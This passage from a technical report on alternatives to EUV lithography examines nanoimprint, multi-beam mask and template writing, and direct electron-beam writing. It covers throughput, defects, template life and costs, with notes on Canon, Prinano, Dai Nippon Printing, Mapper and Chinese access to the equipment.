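The news weakens one reason for pessimism, which was that Chinese chipmakers had long avoided domestic scanners, so the toolmakers could not learn from production. According to Stanciuc, Huawei is now paying suppliers to develop lithography equipment and helping them get it into factories. Huawei is also testing the Yuliangsheng machine on its own production lines. This makes the early end of the immersion range somewhat more plausible. The reported Zeiss lenses make it less plausible, because China cannot make hundreds of scanners with lenses it has no regular way to buy. The forecast would be wrong if SMIC were making thousands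 of 7 nm wafers a month before 2032 with Chinese scanners printing the critical layers.

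## Nanoimprint: stamping the pattern instead of projecting it

A nanoimprint machine presses a patterned template into liquid resist, hardens the resist with ultraviolet light and lifts the template off. It needs no 13.5 nm light source or precision mirrors. Canon has worked on the method since 2004, and in 2014 it bought Molecular Imprints, a Texas company that had developed the version best suited to chips. Canon's FPA-1200NZ2C machine has been on general sale since October 2023. It can print lines about as fine as EUV can, but defects and worn templates have so far kept it out of advanced processor production.

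### One imprint, step by step

Sreenivasan (2017), in *Nanoimprint lithography steppers for volume fabrication of leading-edge semiconductor integrated circuits*, describes the process. The chipmaker first coats the wafer with an adhesion layer 1 to 2 nm thick. The machine then repeats the same steps in each field of 26 by 33 mm:

1. **Jet the resist.** Inkjet nozzles place 10,000 to 100,000 tiny drops on the field, with more resist where the template has more to fill. One pass takes a third of a second, according to Koch and Patel (2025), in *Nanoimprint Lithography*. The machine coats one field at a time because the thin liquid evaporates.
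2. **Bow the template.** The template is a quartz plate, only about 1 mm thick behind the pattern. Gas pressure makes it bulge by 10 to 15 micrometres, so that its centre touches the drops first. As the machine releases the pressure, contact spreads outwards and drives out the air.
3. **Fill the pattern.** Capillary action draws the resist into the recesses, and any small bubbles dissolve. A film of resist some 13 to 25 nm thick stays between the template and the wafer, so the two never quite touch.
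4. **Align.** While the resist is still liquid, microscopes look through the template at marks near its four corners. The stage shifts the wafer, and 16 actuators squeeze the template's edges to correct its size and shape. A laser also heats chosen parts of the wafer to remove more complicated distortions, as Canon's *Nanoimprint Lithography* explains.
5. **Cure.** A flash of ultraviolet light hardens the resist in about 0.1 seconds.
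6. **Separate.** The machine lifts the template, again in about 0.1 seconds. The resist grips the wafer at least 25 times more strongly than it grips the template, but an uneven pull can still shear off the pattern.

The stage then moves to the next field. After the last field, the chipmaker etches away the thin residual film and then transfers the pattern into the layer below, as after any other exposure.

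Filling and alignment take most of the time needed to imprint a field. In 2017 they took about 1.1 of the 1.5 seconds. Koch and Patel now put the whole cycle at 1.3 seconds. A wafer has about 100 fields, including partial ones at the edge, so the imprints take 130 seconds. Swapping and measuring wafers adds another 10%, which brings the total to 143 seconds, or 25 wafers per hour. Canon sells four such cells as one machine, which gives 100 wafers per hour. ASML's main EUV scanner is rated at 220 wafers per hour and its immersion scanners at 330.

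Canon could raise the speed by cutting the filling time, but more bubbles would then remain in the resist. A throughput figure therefore means little without a defect count taken at the same speed. A larger template also raises the speed but reduces accuracy. In *Multi-field imprint technology*, Nakasugi, Fukuhara and colleagues (2021) used a 46 by 28 mm template and reached the equivalent of 160 wafers per hour, with an overlay of around 7 nm.

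### Resolution, power and price

Nanoimprint has no diffraction limit, so the template sets the resolution. Laboratory experiments have copied features smaller than 3 nm. Canon's *FPA-1200NZ2C* lists a minimum linewidth of 14 nm for the company's nanoimprint machine, and Canon expects better templates to reduce this to 10 nm. The method also avoids the random variation in photon numbers that breaks fine lines in EUV.

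One imprint can reproduce bends, holes and lines of different widths, none of which spacer patterning handles well. It can also form two levels at once. The flash maker Kioxia has used a stepped template to shape wiring trenches and the holes beneath them, then etched both into the wafer together. The lines and spaces in that test were more than 40 nm wide.

The practical limit looks coarser than Canon's 14 nm. SPIE's *Nanoimprint lithography coming into its own* reports that Tomohiro Iwaki, an engineer at Micron's Japanese subsidiary, told a 2024 conference that nanoimprint could reach a pitch of 40 nm, between DUV and EUV. Koch and Patel report that Kioxia and Micron suggest spacer doubling for features below 20 nm, because finer lines on the template come out too rough. On that evidence, a single imprint matches an immersion scanner with one spacer doubling, but is much coarser than the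 26 nm pitch of ordinary EUV. It would still save steps and give designers more freedom.

Power and price favour nanoimprint more clearly. Canon claims that its machine uses 90% less power than an EUV scanner, or about 100 kilowatts against more than 1,000. The EUV scanner is faster, so the saving per wafer is smaller. Each imprinted layer takes about 1 kilowatt-hour per wafer, compared with 4.5 or more for EUV. Koch and Patel estimate that a four-cell machine costs a tenth as much as an EUV scanner, and about a quarter as much per wafer. Neither comparison includes the templates.

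### Defects that repeat in every field

The residual film is so thin that a hard particle thicker than about 25 nm can damage the template. Fine features also break off under repeated stamping, which leaves a fault in the template and a loose particle that may cause another fault. Optical masks don't wear this way because they never touch the wafer.

A damaged template prints the same fault in every field of every wafer until someone replaces it. The share of chips this ruins depends on their size. A fatal fault at one point in the template ruins a sixth of the output if the field holds six phone-sized dies, and all of it if one large AI processor fills the field.

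Other defects occur at random. Bubbles leave gaps, thin features fall over, and organic vapours in the air create spots that the resist does not cover. Canon has greatly reduced these defects. In 2017, Sreenivasan reported 1.1 defects per square centimetre at 80 wafers per hour. In *Metrology Requirements for Nanoimprint Lithography*, Resnick (2026) reported 32 measurements over five months, none above 0.03 per square centimetre, on test lines with a half-pitch of 20 to 29 nm. Resnick, who works for Canon's American subsidiary, considers that result stable enough for mass production of 3D NAND flash.

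Nanoimprint leaves too many defects for processors. Sreenivasan gives a limit of 1 to 10 defects per square centimetre for a memory layer but only 0.01 for a logic layer. A simple yield model that treats every defect as fatal shows why the logic limit is so low. At 0.03 defects per square centimetre, 21% of 8-square-centimetre dies would fail in a single layer, and fewer than one in a hundred would work after 20 such layers. Even at 0.01, only 20% would survive all 20 layers.

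Memory chips tolerate more defects because they repeat the same small cell billions of times. Designers add spare rows and columns of cells, and after testing, the manufacturer redirects the addresses of faulty cells to the spares. The same repair works for a fault that the template prints in every field. Most circuits in a processor have no spare copy, although large AI chips include some spare blocks.

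### Overlay

Canon specifies an overlay of 4 nm or better. Koch and Patel consider this about four times too large for the critical layers of advanced chips, which is consistent with the 0.9 nm overlay of ASML's main EUV scanner. They attribute part of the gap to Canon's machine having only one stage. ASML's scanners have two, so they can measure marks all over one wafer while exposing another. Canon's machine reads marks only at the corners of each field during the imprint, so it gathers about a tenth as much information. Koch and Patel think Canon could fix this, but might have to redesign the machine.

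Canon has measured smaller alignment errors than its specification allows. *High volume semiconductor manufacturing using nanoimprint lithography* (Hamaya, Seki and colleagues, 2018) reports an error between an imprinted layer and one printed by an immersion scanner of about 4 nm in 2017 and 3.4 nm in 2018. Resnick's 2026 talk gave an average of 2.4 nm in the direction with the larger error.

That would be enough for some DRAM. *Nanoimprint lithography performance advances for new application spaces* (Ifuku, Yonekawa and colleagues, 2024) puts the overlay budget for critical DRAM layers at 15 to 20% of the half-pitch, or 2.1 to 2.8 nm for a half-pitch of 14 nm. Iwaki also said that nanoimprint already met Micron's general overlay requirements at the tightest pitch. Overlay therefore looks like a smaller obstacle than defects, at least in memory.

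### How long a template lasts

Published figures for template life differ by a factor of 40 or more. Koch and Patel report that customers trying the machine get about 50 wafers from a template, and that Canon claims more than ten times as many. Canon's conference papers give higher figures. Hamaya and colleagues reported up to 125 lots, or about 3,100 wafers at the usual 25 per lot, with a test pattern of contact holes. A later Canon abstract published by SPIE gives 81 lots, or about 2,000 wafers, and Resnick gives 80 lots.

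Particles shed by Canon's machine cannot explain a template life of 50 wafers. Resnick reports that several stations now add only one particle per 2,500 wafers, so one template in 50 would encounter such a particle before the customer discarded it. Wafers in a real factory may carry more particles. Toshihiro Ifuku of Canon said in 2024 that most of the defects in one evaluation were already on the incoming wafers. Production patterns may also break more easily than test patterns, or customers may reject a template after fewer new faults than Canon allows.

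Resnick's figure of 80 lots corresponds to a rise of 0.1 defects per square centimetre, or almost one new repeating fault per template over a whole field. Memory could tolerate that, but more than half of the templates would have a fault somewhere in a processor die of 8 square centimetres.

The table shows how many templates a chipmaker would use. The middle column assumes one four-cell machine stamping 100 wafers per hour around the clock. The last column assumes a factory that starts 50,000 wafers a month and imprints 20 layers on each, or a million imprints in total.

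| Wafers per template | Templates per day, one machine | Templates per month, whole factory |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 4.8 | 2,000 |
| 2,000 | 1.2 | 500 |

An optical mask lasts for well over 100,000 wafers. If the factory made a single product, 20 masks would last at least two months. In that time, nanoimprint would use 40,000 templates at the customers' figure for template life, or 4,000 if each template lasted 500 wafers.

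The machines would be easier to supply. At 90% uptime, about 15 of them could make the million imprints. But at 50 wafers per template, each cell would need a new template every two hours, and every $1,000 in template price would add $400 to the cost of a finished wafer. At 500 wafers per template, it would add $40. Template makers stamp working copies from a master, so a copy costs far less than the master, but inspecting a copy takes about as long as using it up.

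*绕开DUV的中国答卷* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, adds that nobody can yet predict when a particular template will fail. Process engineers learn how long a template lasts by trial and error, and one that fails early can delay a whole batch of wafers.

### What chipmakers have done with it

Toshiba was the first chipmaker to investigate Canon's type of nanoimprint. By 2012, more than 90% of its test wires worked, each 10 metres long and folded back and forth at a half-pitch of 26 nm. Canon (2017) announced that it had supplied an FPA-1200NZ2C to the Yokkaichi plant of Toshiba Memory, now Kioxia, and presented this as a step towards the first mass production of memory by nanoimprint.

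Eight years later Kioxia was still evaluating the method. Koch and Patel found that Kioxia and Micron were testing the machine in research plants or having Canon process wafers for them. At conferences over the previous two years, both companies had repeated the same complaints about defects and the cost and lifespan of templates. One presentation called defects "the biggest weakness for nanoimprint". Both companies would gain from a cheaper rival to EUV, so their criticism is more credible than a competitor's would be.

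In Micron's 2024 results from a real chip, Iwaki described rough edges that left voids, which then filled with metal, and "blowouts" where part of the pattern seemed to have burst. He thought misalignment and tight margins between layers caused both faults. They appeared at only a few places in the layout, and he expected adding features there to reduce or remove them. Kioxia's *Design process integration enabling the productivity enhancement for nanoimprint lithography* (2022) similarly concludes that designers must accept some special restrictions, because engineers have fewer ways to tune an imprint than an optical exposure.

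SK hynix joined Toshiba's work around 2015. *NIL defect performance toward high volume mass production* (Hatano, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2016) reports on defects from that collaboration. According to 虎嗅网, SK hynix has since acquired Canon's machine for tests and development aimed at 3D NAND. The same article cites a consultancy's claim that Samsung has mass-produced 176-layer flash with nanoimprint since 2020, but also describes earlier use by Samsung and others as internal validation. The claim is too poorly supported to count as evidence of production.

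In September 2024 Canon shipped a machine to the Texas Institute for Electronics, a consortium backed by Intel and Samsung. Canon (2024) said the institute would use it for research and prototypes. Resnick thanked Intel for some of the data in the talk, so Intel has probably been testing nanoimprint too.

Canon's account is more hopeful than its customers'. In the introduction to an interview with two of its engineers on its website, Canon says customers have been making final adjustments to mass-production lines. One of the engineers named longer template life and lower cost as the next goals, and Kioxia and Micron complain about the same two issues. Research continues at finer dimensions. *Novel Patterning Technologies 2026* (Ruiz and Farrell, 2026) includes a paper on fitting nanoimprint into processes with a half-pitch of 10 to 19 nm.

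Nanoimprint is no longer Canon's only product for patterns finer than its 248 nm scanners can print. *时隔24年，佳能再次推出ArF干式半导体光刻机新产品* (辛, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Canon announced its first dry 193 nm scanner in 24 years. The scanner's numerical aperture of 0.93 is too low for it to replace immersion or nanoimprint on the finest layers.

### Prinano and the Chinese market

The Chinese company Prinano, founded in 2017, makes two kinds of nanoimprint machine. One, the PL-SR, works field by field, like Canon's. Prinano delivered the first PL-SR in August 2025 to a Chinese maker of specialised chips and claimed linewidths below 10 nm, according to TrendForce's *China’s Prinano Delivers First Homegrown Nanoimprint Lithography Machine, Challenging Canon* (2025). Linewidth is weak evidence of whether a machine can make processors, and van Gerven (2025), in *China’s Prinano delivers first domestic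 nanoimprint litho tool*, treated the PL-SR's overlay and throughput as open questions.

The PL-AS presses a template onto the whole wafer at once. In June 2026 a Shenzhen company that makes photonic chips, which guide light instead of switching currents, received one to use in place of an imported DUV scanner. Prinano claims that chips made this way cost a tenth as much as with DUV. Even if that holds in volume production, it is weak evidence about the cost of making processors, because a photonic chip usually has fewer than ten layers, sometimes only three or four, which makes alignment much easier. TrendForce reports that the PL-AS aligns layers to within 100 nm, 25 times Canon's specified error, and that Prinano does not intend to compete in advanced processors or AI chips.

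Chinese chipmakers might benefit more from Canon's machine, if they could buy it. Koch and Patel believe that American export controls cover it and that Japan's probably do too. But they point out that Japan's rules do not prohibit re-export, so a machine sold to another country could end up in China. They think SMIC or a company linked to Huawei might try it despite the defects, for lack of a better option. The buyer would also need a steady supply of templates, which would be harder to hide than a single machine.

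### Where it could enter production first

Optical parts are the easiest market for nanoimprint. Photonic chips, sensors and metalenses (flat lenses made of tiny pillars) need fine features but few aligned layers, and most can tolerate some defects. Nanoimprint also has fewer established production lines to displace in this market. Thomas Uhrmann of the equipment maker EV Group says in Semiconductor Engineering's *Nanoimprint Finally Finds Its Footing* that chipmakers will keep using standard lithography where it already does the job and has spare capacity. Adding nanoimprint to an existing factory requires new machines, materials and procedures, which can cancel the saving on a single layer.

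Sreenivasan explains that developers chose flash memory as their first chip target because it tolerates defects and has looser overlay limits than DRAM. But DUV can already print the holes that 3D flash needs, so nanoimprint would have to win on cost alone. DRAM has more to gain from finer printing, and Micron sees nanoimprint as a way to replace EUV on DRAM's less demanding layers. Yamakawa, Ifuku and colleagues (2024), in *Nanoimprint lithography performance*, also test nanoimprint on wiring and on the cuts that divide lines.

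Even a limited role for nanoimprint in DRAM could ease the shortage of EUV scanners. Patel's figures for a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips include 170,000 DRAM wafers, each with just under five EUV passes. Replacing one pass per wafer with nanoimprint would free 170,000 of the 2 million EUV passes the gigawatt requires, or about 8%. This would take 3,400 templates if each lasted for 50 wafers, or 340 if each lasted for 500.

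## Writing masks and templates as a shared bottleneck

EUV, multipatterning and nanoimprint all copy a pattern that another machine has drawn. For the finest layers, that machine is an electron-beam writer, which draws the pattern on a mask or master template. Only direct writing, in which electron beams draw on the wafer itself, skips this step. Lasers can draw the coarser masks, and in a typical year they write most of the world's photomasks, according to Semiconductor Digest. A shortage of electron-beam writers, or of machines to inspect the masks and templates they produce, could still hold back several alternatives to EUV at once.

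### How a multi-beam writer draws a mask

Older electron-beam writers have a single beam, which they shape into small rectangles and use to build up the pattern one rectangle at a time. Modern masks need enormous numbers of rectangles, because design software adds curves and tiny extra shapes that help the scanner print accurately. Klein and Platzgummer (2016), in *MBMW-101*, describe the Austrian company IMS Nanofabrication's solution, a writer with 262,000 beams, each 20 nm wide. It works in four steps:

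1. **Split the beam.** Lenses spread the electrons from a single source into a wide, parallel beam. A plate with a grid of tiny holes divides it into separate beams.
2. **Switch each beam.** Every beam passes between two electrodes on a chip. A small voltage bends the beam so that it hits a barrier further down. Without the voltage, the beam continues to the mask.
3. **Shrink the grid.** More lenses reduce the whole grid of beams about 200 times and focus it on the blank, a coated glass plate with resist on top.
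4. **Sweep the blank.** A stage moves the blank under the beams while the chip switches them on and off.

Several beams expose each spot in turn, which evens out faults in individual beams. The mask writer also varies how long each beam stays on, because a partial dose at the edge of a line shifts the edge by less than the width of a beam. The mask maker then develops the resist, etches the pattern into the layer below, inspects the mask and repairs any faults.

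### What sets the writing time

A multi-beam writer sweeps the whole area whether the pattern is simple or complex. Its speed depends on the area, the dose (here the electric charge per unit area), the beam current and the rate at which computers can supply the pattern data. The time needed to deliver the charge is

exposure time = area × dose / beam current

Aibara, Matsumoto and colleagues (2024), in *Recent progress of multi-beam mask writer MBM-3000*, describe a machine from the Japanese company NuFlare whose beams are 12 nm wide and carry 3.6 amperes per square centimetre. Peters and Stolberg (2023), in *Multi-Beam Writers Are Driving EUV Mask Development*, report that it has 500,000 beams and a writing time of 10 hours. The combined beam current is therefore about 2.6 microamperes. A full scanner field covers 137 square centimetres on the mask, and a realistic dose for an advanced mask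 is 150 microcoulombs per square centimetre. Exposing the whole field at that dose would take 137 × 150 / 2.6 seconds, or 2.2 hours. Much of the remaining time probably goes on loading data, moving the stage and giving some parts of the pattern more than the standard dose.

Mask makers could save time with a more sensitive resist, but the lines would be rougher. Even at 150 microcoulombs per square centimetre, only about nine electrons land on each square nanometre, and that number varies randomly, as the number of photons does in an EUV exposure.

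Mask writing also involves a lot of data. IMS's 2016 machine receives 120 gigabits per second and writes a full mask in under 10 hours. Ten hours at that rate would be 540 terabytes.

Production masks can take longer than these ratings suggest. Peters and Stolberg report that Samsung needed 14 to 18 hours to write an EUV mask. That is still much faster than a single-beam machine. The mask maker Tekscend Photomask (2024) said its new IMS machine would cut the writing time for complex masks from several days to 7–12 hours. Trojer, Löschner and Platzgummer (2026) report in *Electron Multibeam Mask Writing for Leading-Edge Chip Manufacturing* that IMS's latest model has 590,000 beams and writes EUV masks for 2 nm chips more than ten times as fast as single-beam machines.

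### Who makes the equipment

IMS and NuFlare are the two established makers of multi-beam mask writers. Intel owns most of IMS. In 2023 it agreed to sell about 10% to TSMC, valuing IMS at $4.3 billion, after an earlier sale to the investment firm Bain Capital (Intel, 2023). NuFlare has since released a newer model, the MBM-4000, which won an industry award in June 2026 (PR Times, *Received Excellence Award at 'Semiconductor of the Year 2026'*, 2026).

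Mask inspection tools and EUV mask blanks also come from a handful of companies. Lasertec of Japan makes machines that inspect EUV masks with EUV light, which can reveal faults buried in the mask's mirror coating that other methods miss. Industry experts surveyed in 2023 estimated that 30% of EUV masks were inspected this way that year and predicted 63% for 2026, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *Luminaries like high NA EUV and curvilinear photomasks*. KLA of the United States is the main supplier of other mask inspection tools. Hoya and AGC, both Japanese, make most EUV blanks.

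The market for writers is small. IMS had about 50 multi-beam machines in the field in mid-2023, seven years after its first production model, an average of roughly seven a year. TD Cowen, quoted by LaPedus, estimates that ASML can build 63 EUV scanners in 2026.

Mask writers do not seem to be in short supply now. JEOL, the Japanese company that builds the platform for IMS's machines, said in its June 2026 annual report that demand for multi-beam writers was still slow because its main customers had resumed investment later than expected. Industry experts cited by Semiconductor Digest link demand for these writers to the number of EUV scanners installed worldwide, so orders could pick up as ASML expands.

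China's access is harder to establish. Trojer and colleagues name Intel, Micron, Samsung, SK hynix and TSMC as the main customers, and there is little public sign of a Chinese multi-beam writer in production use. But China has been buying single-beam machines. Quartr's *JEOL (6951) Q3 2025 earnings summary* describes demand for them as strong, "especially in China". That supply may be shrinking. Quartr's *JEOL Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026) reports that JEOL's sales fell by 39% in the quarter to June 2026, partly because of tighter export controls, though it does not single out mask writers.

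Single-beam writers are adequate for SMIC's multipatterning, because the finest lines an immersion scanner can print, 38 nm wide, are 152 nm wide on the mask and easy to draw. Masks for a Chinese EUV scanner would be harder to write, and 95% of respondents in the 2023 survey agreed that EUV masks need multi-beam writers. But mask makers relied mainly on single beams down to the 5 nm generation, and a country with only a few important designs could accept several days per mask. At three days each, ten machines could write 20 EUV masks in less than a week. China would probably find it harder to replace flawless blanks and EUV inspection machines, because taking more time doesn't make up for defects that can't be detected.

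### Enlarged masks and full-size templates

A scanner's optics shrink the mask's image fourfold, so a chip field of 26 by 33 mm measures 104 by 132 mm on the mask. Errors shrink by the same factor, so if the mask writer puts a line 1.2 nm out of place, the error on the wafer is only 0.3 nm. Nanoimprint has no optics between the template and the wafer, so the template must carry the pattern at its final size, and any error reaches the wafer in full. This helps explain why rough lines on templates have troubled Kioxia and Micron.

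Koch and Patel estimate that the smallest features on advanced photomasks are about 40 nm wide, including the extra shapes that never appear on the wafer. A template for critical layers would need features closer to 20 nm.

The template's smaller area partly makes up for this. Its pattern is a quarter as long and a quarter as wide as the mask's, so it covers one-sixteenth of the area. If features half as wide need beams half as wide, each beam carries a quarter of the current at the same current density, so a given area takes four times as long to write at the same dose. A template would then take 4/16, or a quarter, of the time needed for a mask. If the mask takes 16 hours, the template would take four, or eight if the finer pattern needs twice the dose. Koch and Patel also expect that a master template may take less time to write than a photomask, but they say it will need the very best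 multi-beam writer.

### From master to working template

Four hours is still too long to write a template that customers say wears out after 50 wafers. At that template life, the example factory in the nanoimprint section uses 20,000 templates a month. Writing each one separately would take 80,000 hours a month and require more than 120 writers, over twice the number IMS had in the field in 2023.

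Template makers avoid this by copying in two stages. The electron-beam writer draws one master for each layer. A special nanoimprint machine then stamps the master's pattern into resist on a quartz blank, and the template maker etches it through a chromium film into the quartz to make a sub-master. The template maker copies the sub-masters in the same way to make the working templates that go to the chip factory.

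If a master could make 100 sub-masters, and each sub-master could make 100 working templates, one master would yield 10,000 working templates. Ten months of production across the factory's 20 layers would then need only 20 masters, which would take about 80 hours in total to write. A hundred imprints from each master and sub-master is a modest assumption, since a working template that lasts 50 wafers makes about 5,000 imprints.

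Copying does much less to reduce inspection work, because each copy can pick up a particle, a bubble or a broken line, and a fault in a sub-master passes to every template made from it. Inspecting a template takes about two hours, as long as one cell of Canon's machine takes to wear it out on 50 wafers. Checking 20,000 templates a month would therefore take 40,000 hours, or 61 inspection machines at 90% uptime, for a factory that needs only about 15 four-cell imprint machines. Koch and Patel calculate that equipping one modern factory would take roughly a year's worldwide output of mask inspection tools. If each template lasted 500 wafers, six inspection machines would be enough.

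The practical approach would be to inspect every master, some sub-masters and a sample of the working templates. Sampling works only if faulty copies are rare. Suppose that 5% of unchecked templates have a fatal fault and that a single AI processor fills the field. With 20 imprinted layers, only 36% of wafers (0.95 to the twentieth power) would avoid every faulty template, and the rest would yield no working processors. If 1% of templates were faulty, 82% of wafers would avoid them.

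Checking the printed wafers instead is also difficult, because comparing one field with the next does not reveal a fault that appears in both. The factory would have to compare the wafer with the design, or with a wafer printed by another template. Koch and Patel expect that finding the right level of inspection will take months or years of experiments.

### Dai Nippon Printing's 10 nm template

In December 2025 the Japanese company Dai Nippon Printing (DNP) announced a nanoimprint template with lines 10 nm wide. DNP (2025) said it suited 1.4 nm-generation logic chips and aimed to begin mass production in 2027. The company had started evaluation work and was in talks with chipmakers.

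DNP made the 10 nm lines by writing a coarser pattern with an electron beam and then doubling the number of lines with deposited spacers, as chipmakers do on wafers. A chipmaker using SADP repeats the spacer steps on every wafer, whereas the template maker does them once, on the master. Every imprint then copies the finished lines.

The template removes one obstacle to finer nanoimprint, since Canon had said that better templates could take its machine from 14 nm lines to 10 nm. The template also seems to have finer lines than DNP's EUV masks. Those for chips beyond the 2 nm generation have lines as narrow as 17 nm (DNP), which a scanner would shrink fourfold.

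But DNP has shown only parallel lines, and a circuit also needs cuts and holes. Spacer doubling also brings back layout restrictions that nanoimprint can otherwise avoid. Tom's Hardware's *New 1.4nm nanoimprint lithography template could reduce the need for EUV steps* suggests contact layers as one of the most likely uses, but these consist of holes, which DNP has not shown. The article also says that template life, overlay and defects remain unresolved. A picture of good lines on a new template is not evidence about any of these problems. According to the article, no contract chipmaker has committed to nanoimprint for high-volume production.

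DNP claims only that the template can replace "a portion" of the EUV process. Its nanoimprint sales target for fiscal 2030 is 4 billion yen, roughly $25 million, less than a tenth of the price of one EUV scanner. Even at just $1,000 per template, that would be about 25,000 templates, little more than a month's supply for the example factory at 50 wafers per template. DNP is evidently not planning for nanoimprint to take over advanced logic by 2030.

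### Many designs or many wafers

The next table compares three ways of patterning the 20 chip layers that would normally use EUV. It assumes 16 hours to write an EUV mask, 10 for an immersion mask and four for a master template.

| | EUV | Immersion multipatterning | Nanoimprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks or masters per design | 20 | 40–60 | 20 |
| Finest printed lines, as drawn on the mask or template | 52 nm | 152 nm | 14 nm |
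| Writing time per design | 320 hours | 400–600 hours | 80 hours |
| Working copies for 50,000 wafers | none | none | 20,000 at 50 wafers each |

Multipatterning needs the most masks, but they are easier to draw and cheaper. Koch and Patel put the price of a photomask at $100,000 to more than $1 million. A set of 20 EUV masks at $1 million each would cost $20 million, while a set of 50 immersion masks at $100,000 each would cost $5 million. Peters and Stolberg cite a similar ratio from Joe English of Intel, who said that EUV raised a product's mask cost roughly fourfold.

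Either mask set adds little to the cost of an AI accelerator. Patel counts 55,000 wafers for a gigawatt of Rubin chips, which puts the EUV set at about $360 per wafer and the immersion set at about $90. For a specialised chip that needs only 500 wafers, the sets would cost $40,000 and $10,000 per wafer, so the masks could easily cost more than the manufacturing.

The same pattern holds for writing capacity. Fifty multi-beam writers running 90% of the time could produce about 25,000 EUV masks a year, or about 1,200 sets of 20, if they wrote nothing else. Mask writing would therefore become the bottleneck if companies launched thousands of leading-edge designs a year or revised their designs every few weeks. Cheaper and faster chip design would make both more likely.

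Rapidly expanding production of a few AI chip designs would put far less strain on the mask writers. A gigawatt of Rubin chips, including memory, takes about 2 million EUV passes. A mask lasts for at least 100,000 wafers, so those passes use up no more than 20 masks. Even Patel's ceiling of 200 gigawatts a year would use up at most 4,000 masks, which eight writers could produce. Replacing every EUV pass with two or three immersion exposures would raise that to 10 to 15 writers.

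Nanoimprint is the exception because its demand for templates rises with the number of wafers, even when there are few designs. Making the same 400 million passes a year by nanoimprint would take about 500 of Canon's four-cell machines. If each template lasted for 50 wafers, they would wear out 8 million templates a year, and inspecting them all would take about 2,000 inspection machines. If templates lasted ten times as long, that would fall to 200, still far more than a few thousand EUV masks would need.

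## Electron beams, X-rays and other ways to draw a pattern

Electron beams can draw finer lines than any EUV scanner can print, and they need no mask. An electron-beam machine may spend ten hours writing a mask that is then used for 100,000 wafers, but one that writes directly on wafers has to draw every layer on each of them, which makes it far too slow for volume production. Several start-ups are trying other methods, including X-rays, EUV light from a particle accelerator and beams of helium atoms. Some of these would replace ASML's scanner, while others would replace or assist only one part of it.

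### How fast a beam can write

In direct writing, a beam of electrons crosses a resist-coated wafer and switches on and off to draw the pattern. The exposure time follows from the same formula as for a mask writer:

exposure time = dose × area / beam current

A 300 mm wafer has an area of about 707 square centimetres. At a dose of 30 microcoulombs per square centimetre, exposing all of it takes about 21,200 microcoulombs. An electron beam with a current of 1 microampere delivers 1 microcoulomb per second, so one layer takes nearly six hours. To expose 100 wafers per hour, a machine would have 36 seconds for each wafer and would need a current of about 590 microamperes. A pattern that covers half the wafer needs half as much charge.

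Raising the current in a single beam blurs the pattern, because the electrons repel one another and spread the beam. Slot, Wieland and colleagues gave 0.2 microamperes as the typical maximum for one beam at a resolution of 45 nm in *MAPPER* (2008). Such a beam would need 29 hours to pattern one layer on a wafer, so processing 100 wafers per hour would take about 3,000 beams.

A large current also heats the wafer, which expands and shifts the pattern. The heat increases with the voltage that accelerates the electrons. Slot and colleagues calculated that 150 microamperes would deposit 15 watts at 100 kilovolts but only 0.75 watts at 5 kilovolts, and chose the lower voltage to protect overlay.

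Cutting the dose would save time, but electrons arrive at random, so the number reaching each feature would vary proportionally more. If a feature receives N electrons on average, the standard deviation is the square root of N. Slot and colleagues allowed a variation of 5% (3 sigma), which requires about 4,000 electrons on each square of 45 by 45 nm, and therefore the 30-microcoulomb dose. The same dose delivers only about 320 electrons to a square 13 nm wide, the finest feature an ordinary EUV scanner can print, and the variation rises to 17%. Keeping it at 5% would take 12 times the dose.

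The table applies the same rule to other feature sizes, again for a fully exposed wafer.

| Feature size | Dose per cm² | Time for one layer at 1 microampere | Current for 100 wafers per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 nm | 30 microcoulombs | 6 hours | 0.6 milliamperes |
| 28 nm | 77 microcoulombs | 15 hours | 1.5 milliamperes |
| 13 nm | 360 microcoulombs | 71 hours | 7 milliamperes |
| 8 nm | 950 microcoulombs | 186 hours | 19 milliamperes |

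Direct writing therefore slows down where a substitute for EUV would be most useful. A chipmaker could use a lower dose and accept more variation, but would lose more chips to broken or merged features.

### Mapper's thousands of beams

Mapper Lithography, a Dutch company in Delft, made the main attempt to get round these limits. Its design split the electrons from one source into 13,000 beams of about 12 nanoamperes each. Together they would carry 150 microamperes, enough for 15 wafers per hour before overhead, even with every field scanned twice in case some beams failed. Each beam had its own tiny lenses and never crossed the others, which kept repulsion between electrons low.

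Every beam also needed its own switch. Each beam passed through a hole in a silicon chip, where a voltage normally deflected it into a barrier. A pulse of light on a detector beside the hole removed the voltage and let the beam through to the wafer. As the wafer moved, each beam swept sideways over a strip 2 micrometres wide, so 13,000 beams covered the 26 mm width of a chip field.

The pattern data had to reach the beams as fast as they wrote. Slot and colleagues divided the wafer into 2.25 nm pixels to place edges accurately, which gave 170 trillion pixels per field. Exposing a field in 1.7 seconds required sending 100 trillion pixels per second. At one bit per pixel, that is more than 800 times the data rate of IMS's 2016 mask writer.

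Mapper built a demonstrator with 110 beams. In one test, 99 of them reached the sample and 72 drew lines 45 nm wide. Another 25 were out of focus, and broken optical fibres disabled the remaining two. *Maskless electron beam lithography* (2009) describes the company's plan for production, a cluster of ten machines that would each process 10 wafers per hour.

Mapper never came close to that speed. It installed its first product, the FLX-1200, at the French research institute CEA-Leti in Grenoble. *Performance validation of Mapper's FLX-1200* (Wieland, Pradelles and colleagues, 2019) gives its throughput as one wafer per hour, for patterns down to the 28 nm node. It had 65,000 beams, a tenth of what its optical design allowed. The width of 60 nm lines varied by 8 nm (3 sigma) across a wafer. In tests the machine was capable of an overlay of about 15 nm, some 16 times the error of ASML's main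 EUV scanner.

A factory that starts 50,000 wafers a month, with 20 fine layers on each, needs a million exposures a month. At 90% uptime, that would take about 1,500 machines as fast as the FLX-1200, compared with seven EUV scanners at their rated speed. The FLX-1200 also could not draw the finest layers.

Mapper went bankrupt on 28 December 2018. A month later, ASML (2019) announced that it had agreed to buy Mapper's intellectual property and would offer jobs to Mapper's research and assembly staff. ASML noted that the two companies used electron beams for different purposes. It said the staff would begin working on ASML projects, and made no commitment to finish Mapper's machine.

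### Machines for small runs

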